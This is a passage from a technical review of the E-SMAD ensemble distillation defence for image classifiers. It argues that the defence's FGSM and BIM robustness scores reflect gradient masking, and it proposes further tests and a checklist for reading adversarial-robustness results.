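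4. Train each student to match its soft labels, with its own logits divided by the same temperatures, and also to predict the correct class at a temperature of 1.
5. To classify a new image, average the three students' logits and pick the highest.

Naseem and colleagues expect the shuffling to give the students complementary decision boundaries. The procedure uses no adversarial examples, so all four attacks are new to the defence.

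### From success rates to robust accuracy

With temperatures from 20 to 29, E-SMAD classifies 91.83% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Naseem and colleagues count attack success only on images the model classified correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy is 91.83% times the share of attacks that failed.

| Attack | Limit | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 34.9% | 59.8% |
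| BIM | ε = 0.1 | 40.5% | 54.6% |
| PGD | ε = 0.1 | 88.7% | 10.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Not stated | 100% | 0% |

When tested with FGSM alone, the defence appears to get about 60% of images right under attack. Its accuracy under PGD at the same budget is about 10%, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that.

The 60% figure looks suspicious even without the PGD result. On the 0–1 pixel scale, ε = 0.1 is 25.5/255, about three times the usual 8/255. At only 16/255, the model from the stable single-step training described earlier reached just 36% under PGD, even though it had trained on adversarial examples.

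### The gap between BIM and PGD

BIM and PGD both took ten steps of 0.01. Naseem and colleagues don't describe the starting points, but PGD presumably began at random ones, since otherwise the two attacks would have taken the same steps.

With these settings, PGD should be slightly weaker than BIM. If the loss is nearly linear, BIM moves each pixel by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction, while PGD moves it by an average of 0.075, as in FGSM-RS. Yet PGD succeeded more than twice as often. If both attacks used the same images, at least 48% of those images have an adversarial example that PGD found and BIM missed.

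The gap is absent on the teacher and grows with the students' temperatures. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Model | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| E-SMAD, temperatures 2–11 | 87.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| E-SMAD, temperatures 10–19 | 63.3% | 69.9% | 94.9% |
| E-SMAD, temperatures 20–29 | 34.9% | 40.5% | 88.7% |

Between the lowest and highest temperatures, FGSM's success rate falls by 53 percentage points and PGD's falls by 11. Most of the apparent gain therefore disappears when the attack doesn't start from the clean image.

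Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, shows the same pattern. BIM and PGD both succeed every time on the teacher, but 32.0% and 78.9% of the time, respectively, on E-SMAD at the highest temperatures. On MNIST, the gap between the two attacks is instead on the teacher, where BIM succeeds 22.3% of the time and PGD 54.2%. Their success rates on E-SMAD are almost the same, at 1.8% and 1.9%.

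### What happened to defensive distillation

A wide gap between BIM and PGD is a sign of gradient masking, and E-SMAD is built on defensive distillation, which has shown gradient masking before. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed this defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It trains a teacher and a single student at the same high temperature, then runs the student at a temperature of 1. They tested it with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 18.2%, and raising it to 100 cut the rate to 5.1%.

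Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that the attack used. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images for an undistilled network. They took this as evidence that the student had become smoother and so harder to fool.

FGSM tests seemed to confirm that defensive distillation worked. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that FGSM at ε = 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST images against an ordinary network, but on less than 1.5% against a network distilled at a temperature of 100.

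Carlini and Wagner broke the defence the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They modified the few-pixel attack, mainly by dividing the logits by T before softmax. It then made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had not made the network any safer.

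Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and used their later attack to measure how far each image was from its nearest known adversarial example. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05. Higher temperatures had stopped the old attacks without moving the adversarial examples further away.

The designers, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), accepted this in *Extending Defensive Distillation*. They wrote that attackers could evade the original defence, and that it had destroyed the gradients that attacks such as FGSM need, rather than reducing the model's errors.

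### How a high temperature hides the gradient

If z_i is the logit of class i and y is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + sum over the other classes of p_i · ∇z_i.

When p_y is very close to 1, every term is close to zero. Training at a high temperature causes this by inflating the logits. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

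Suppose the correct class's logit would normally lead by 5, and training at a temperature of 25 raises the lead to 125. At a temperature of 1, the closest rival's probability is then about e⁻¹²⁵, or 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this probability rounds to zero, and FGSM and BIM never leave the clean image. If a random start reduces the lead to 87.5, the rival's probability is about 10⁻³⁸, which is large enough for PGD to move the image because it uses only the gradient's sign.

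This account fits the CIFAR-10 results well. It explains why the gap grows with temperature, why a random start helps so much, and why FGSM still works on images with a smaller lead.

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, found a similar pattern without distillation. They trained ordinary networks at various temperatures and attacked them at a temperature of 1. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 0% for a training temperature of 1, 0.6% for 10 and 91.1% for 30. Under an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, accuracy for a training temperature of 30 was 43.4%. Xuan and colleagues describe the networks as robust to untargeted attacks but not to targeted ones. That can't be true robustness, because any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack.

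The effect also occurs without an unusual temperature. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found it in conventionally trained networks with large logits. One CIFAR-10 network had 28.7% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255. When they also ran FGSM towards the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again, accuracy fell to 9.9%.

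Masking therefore probably explains E-SMAD's FGSM and BIM scores, but the teacher's result doesn't fit. The teacher also trained at a temperature of 20, so its logits should be large too, yet BIM succeeded against it on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images. The attack on the teacher may have kept the temperature at 20, which would preserve the gradient, but Naseem and colleagues don't give the temperature for that attack.

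### Tests that would settle it

PGD has already shown that FGSM and BIM missed many adversarial examples within the budget. What remains uncertain is why they missed them, and whether the last 10% of images are truly robust. A few additional tests would answer most of this:

- Count the images with a gradient of exactly zero. This is one of six automatic checks that Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose for finding faults in an attack. A high count on E-SMAD and a low one on the teacher would point directly to masking.
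- Divide the averaged logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and rerun BIM. Croce and Hein did this with PGD on another CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of the gradient had been zero, and rescaling alone made the attack far more effective. A failure here would not rule out masking, since FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the same repair.
- Run PGD with AutoAttack's DLR loss, towards each wrong class in turn.
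- Give the ensemble the adversarial examples made against the teacher. This needs no new attack. If they fool E-SMAD more often than BIM's own 40.5%, its gradients are misleading.
- Add random noise of up to 0.1 without any gradient steps. This would show how much of PGD's success comes from the random start itself.
- Run PGD for hundreds of steps from several starts. Ten steps of ε/10 are the same settings that made ADP look robust.

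The tester should also check that PGD returns the best image it found. Pintor and colleagues discovered that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image, even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

### How much the ensemble adds

Naseem and colleagues also give the average result for a single student, so the effects of distillation and ensembling can be separated. On CIFAR-10 at the highest temperatures, FGSM succeeds on 90.8% of images against the teacher, 36.4% against the average student and 34.9% against the ensemble. A single student therefore accounts for 54.4 points of the 55.9-point reduction. Compared with the average student, the ensemble lowers the success rate of BIM from 41.8% to 40.5% but raises that of PGD from 87.8% to 88.7%.

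These differences are too small to support a claim either way. The success rates for single models are all multiples of 0.1%, which suggests that each attack used 1,000 images. If so, the sampling error on a rate near 35% is about plus or minus three percentage points. The ensemble's clearest benefit on CIFAR-10 is clean accuracy, which rises from 90.65% to 91.83%.

The training method may explain the small effect. Each student divides its logits by the same temperatures as the teacher's, so a student that copied the teacher's logits exactly would match the teacher's soft labels however the temperatures were shuffled. The shuffling changes which mistakes matter most during training, but all the students are still trained towards the same logits.

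The MNIST results are more favourable to the ensemble. With temperatures from 2 to 11, PGD succeeded on 27.1% of images against the average student and 16.0% against the three students together. A useful control would be three students trained at one shared temperature, which would show whether the shuffling helps or any three students would do as well.

### The comparison with other ensembles

Naseem and colleagues compare E-SMAD with ADP, GAL and GPMR, a method that trains ensemble members to have gradients of similar length but different directions. E-SMAD has the lowest attack success rate in 8 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. Six of those eight are under FGSM and BIM, the two attacks that start from the clean image.

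On Fashion-MNIST, the ranking depends on the attack:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | BIM success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 94.64% | 80.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPMR | 90.62% | 48.9% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| GAL | 92.24% | 47.9% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| E-SMAD | 94.70% | 22.9% | 32.0% | 78.9% |

E-SMAD ranks first of the four defences under FGSM but third under PGD. Counting the attacks on which it ranks first hides this difference, because FGSM and BIM are similar and can fail for the same reason. The comparison is also easier to win because it includes ADP, which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken with a tenth of the budget used here.

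### What the results leave open

The attack budget makes it hard to compare E-SMAD with defences outside the paper. Naseem and colleagues don't state the norm or the pixel scale. If they applied ε = 0.1 to pixels already normalised to unit standard deviation, the budget on CIFAR-10 would be about 6/255 instead of 25.5/255. At 25.5/255, 10% accuracy under PGD would not be a poor score for a network trained without adversarial examples, although a stronger attack might well reduce it to zero. Under either reading, the result doesn't show E-SMAD's accuracy at 8/255.

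The Carlini-Wagner results are even harder to interpret. Without a distance limit, this attack should eventually succeed on every image, so the useful result is the distance it needed, which Naseem and colleagues don't report. On MNIST the attack succeeded on only 30.9% of images against E-SMAD and 30.5% against the teacher, so either it had a limit or it stopped too early. It ran for 100 iterations per search, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 when they compared objectives. The 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 shows that adversarial examples exist at some distance, which is true of any classifier.

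The evaluation also lacks an adaptive attack, which for this defence would start with the large logits. Naseem and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that the Carlini-Wagner attack defeated defensive distillation, but they don't discuss masking in their own results. They attribute the high PGD and Carlini-Wagner success rates to the strength of those attacks.

They acknowledge that robustness under both attacks "remains limited" on CIFAR-10, and that temperature scaling alone can't remove the vulnerability. They leave larger datasets and different numbers and designs of students to future work. These limits are fair, but they don't include the possibility that the FGSM and BIM scores may not measure robustness correctly. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that E-SMAD resists attacks that start from the clean image and use the ordinary loss.

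### A checklist for results tables

Carlini and colleagues offer a much longer checklist for evaluations, with the warning that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item. The following checks need only a paper's tables and its description of the attacks:

1. Find the norm, ε and the pixel scale, and convert ε to the 0–1 scale.
2. Find the clean accuracy and the number of attacked images, then convert success rates to robust accuracy.
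3. Multiply the step size by the number of steps. If the result is not well above ε, the attack may have stopped too early.
4. Compare FGSM, BIM and PGD at the same budget. Be suspicious if FGSM does the most damage or if BIM and PGD differ widely.
5. For an attack with no limit, expect 100% success and look for the distances.
6. Look for results at several budgets, including one large enough to break any classifier.
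7. Look for a transfer attack, an attack without gradients and an attack designed for this defence.
8. Compare an ensemble with its average member and with the same number of ordinary models.
9. Check whether anyone has already broken the rival defences.
10. Use the union accuracy if the paper gives it, and otherwise treat the lowest score at the stated budget as the upper bound.
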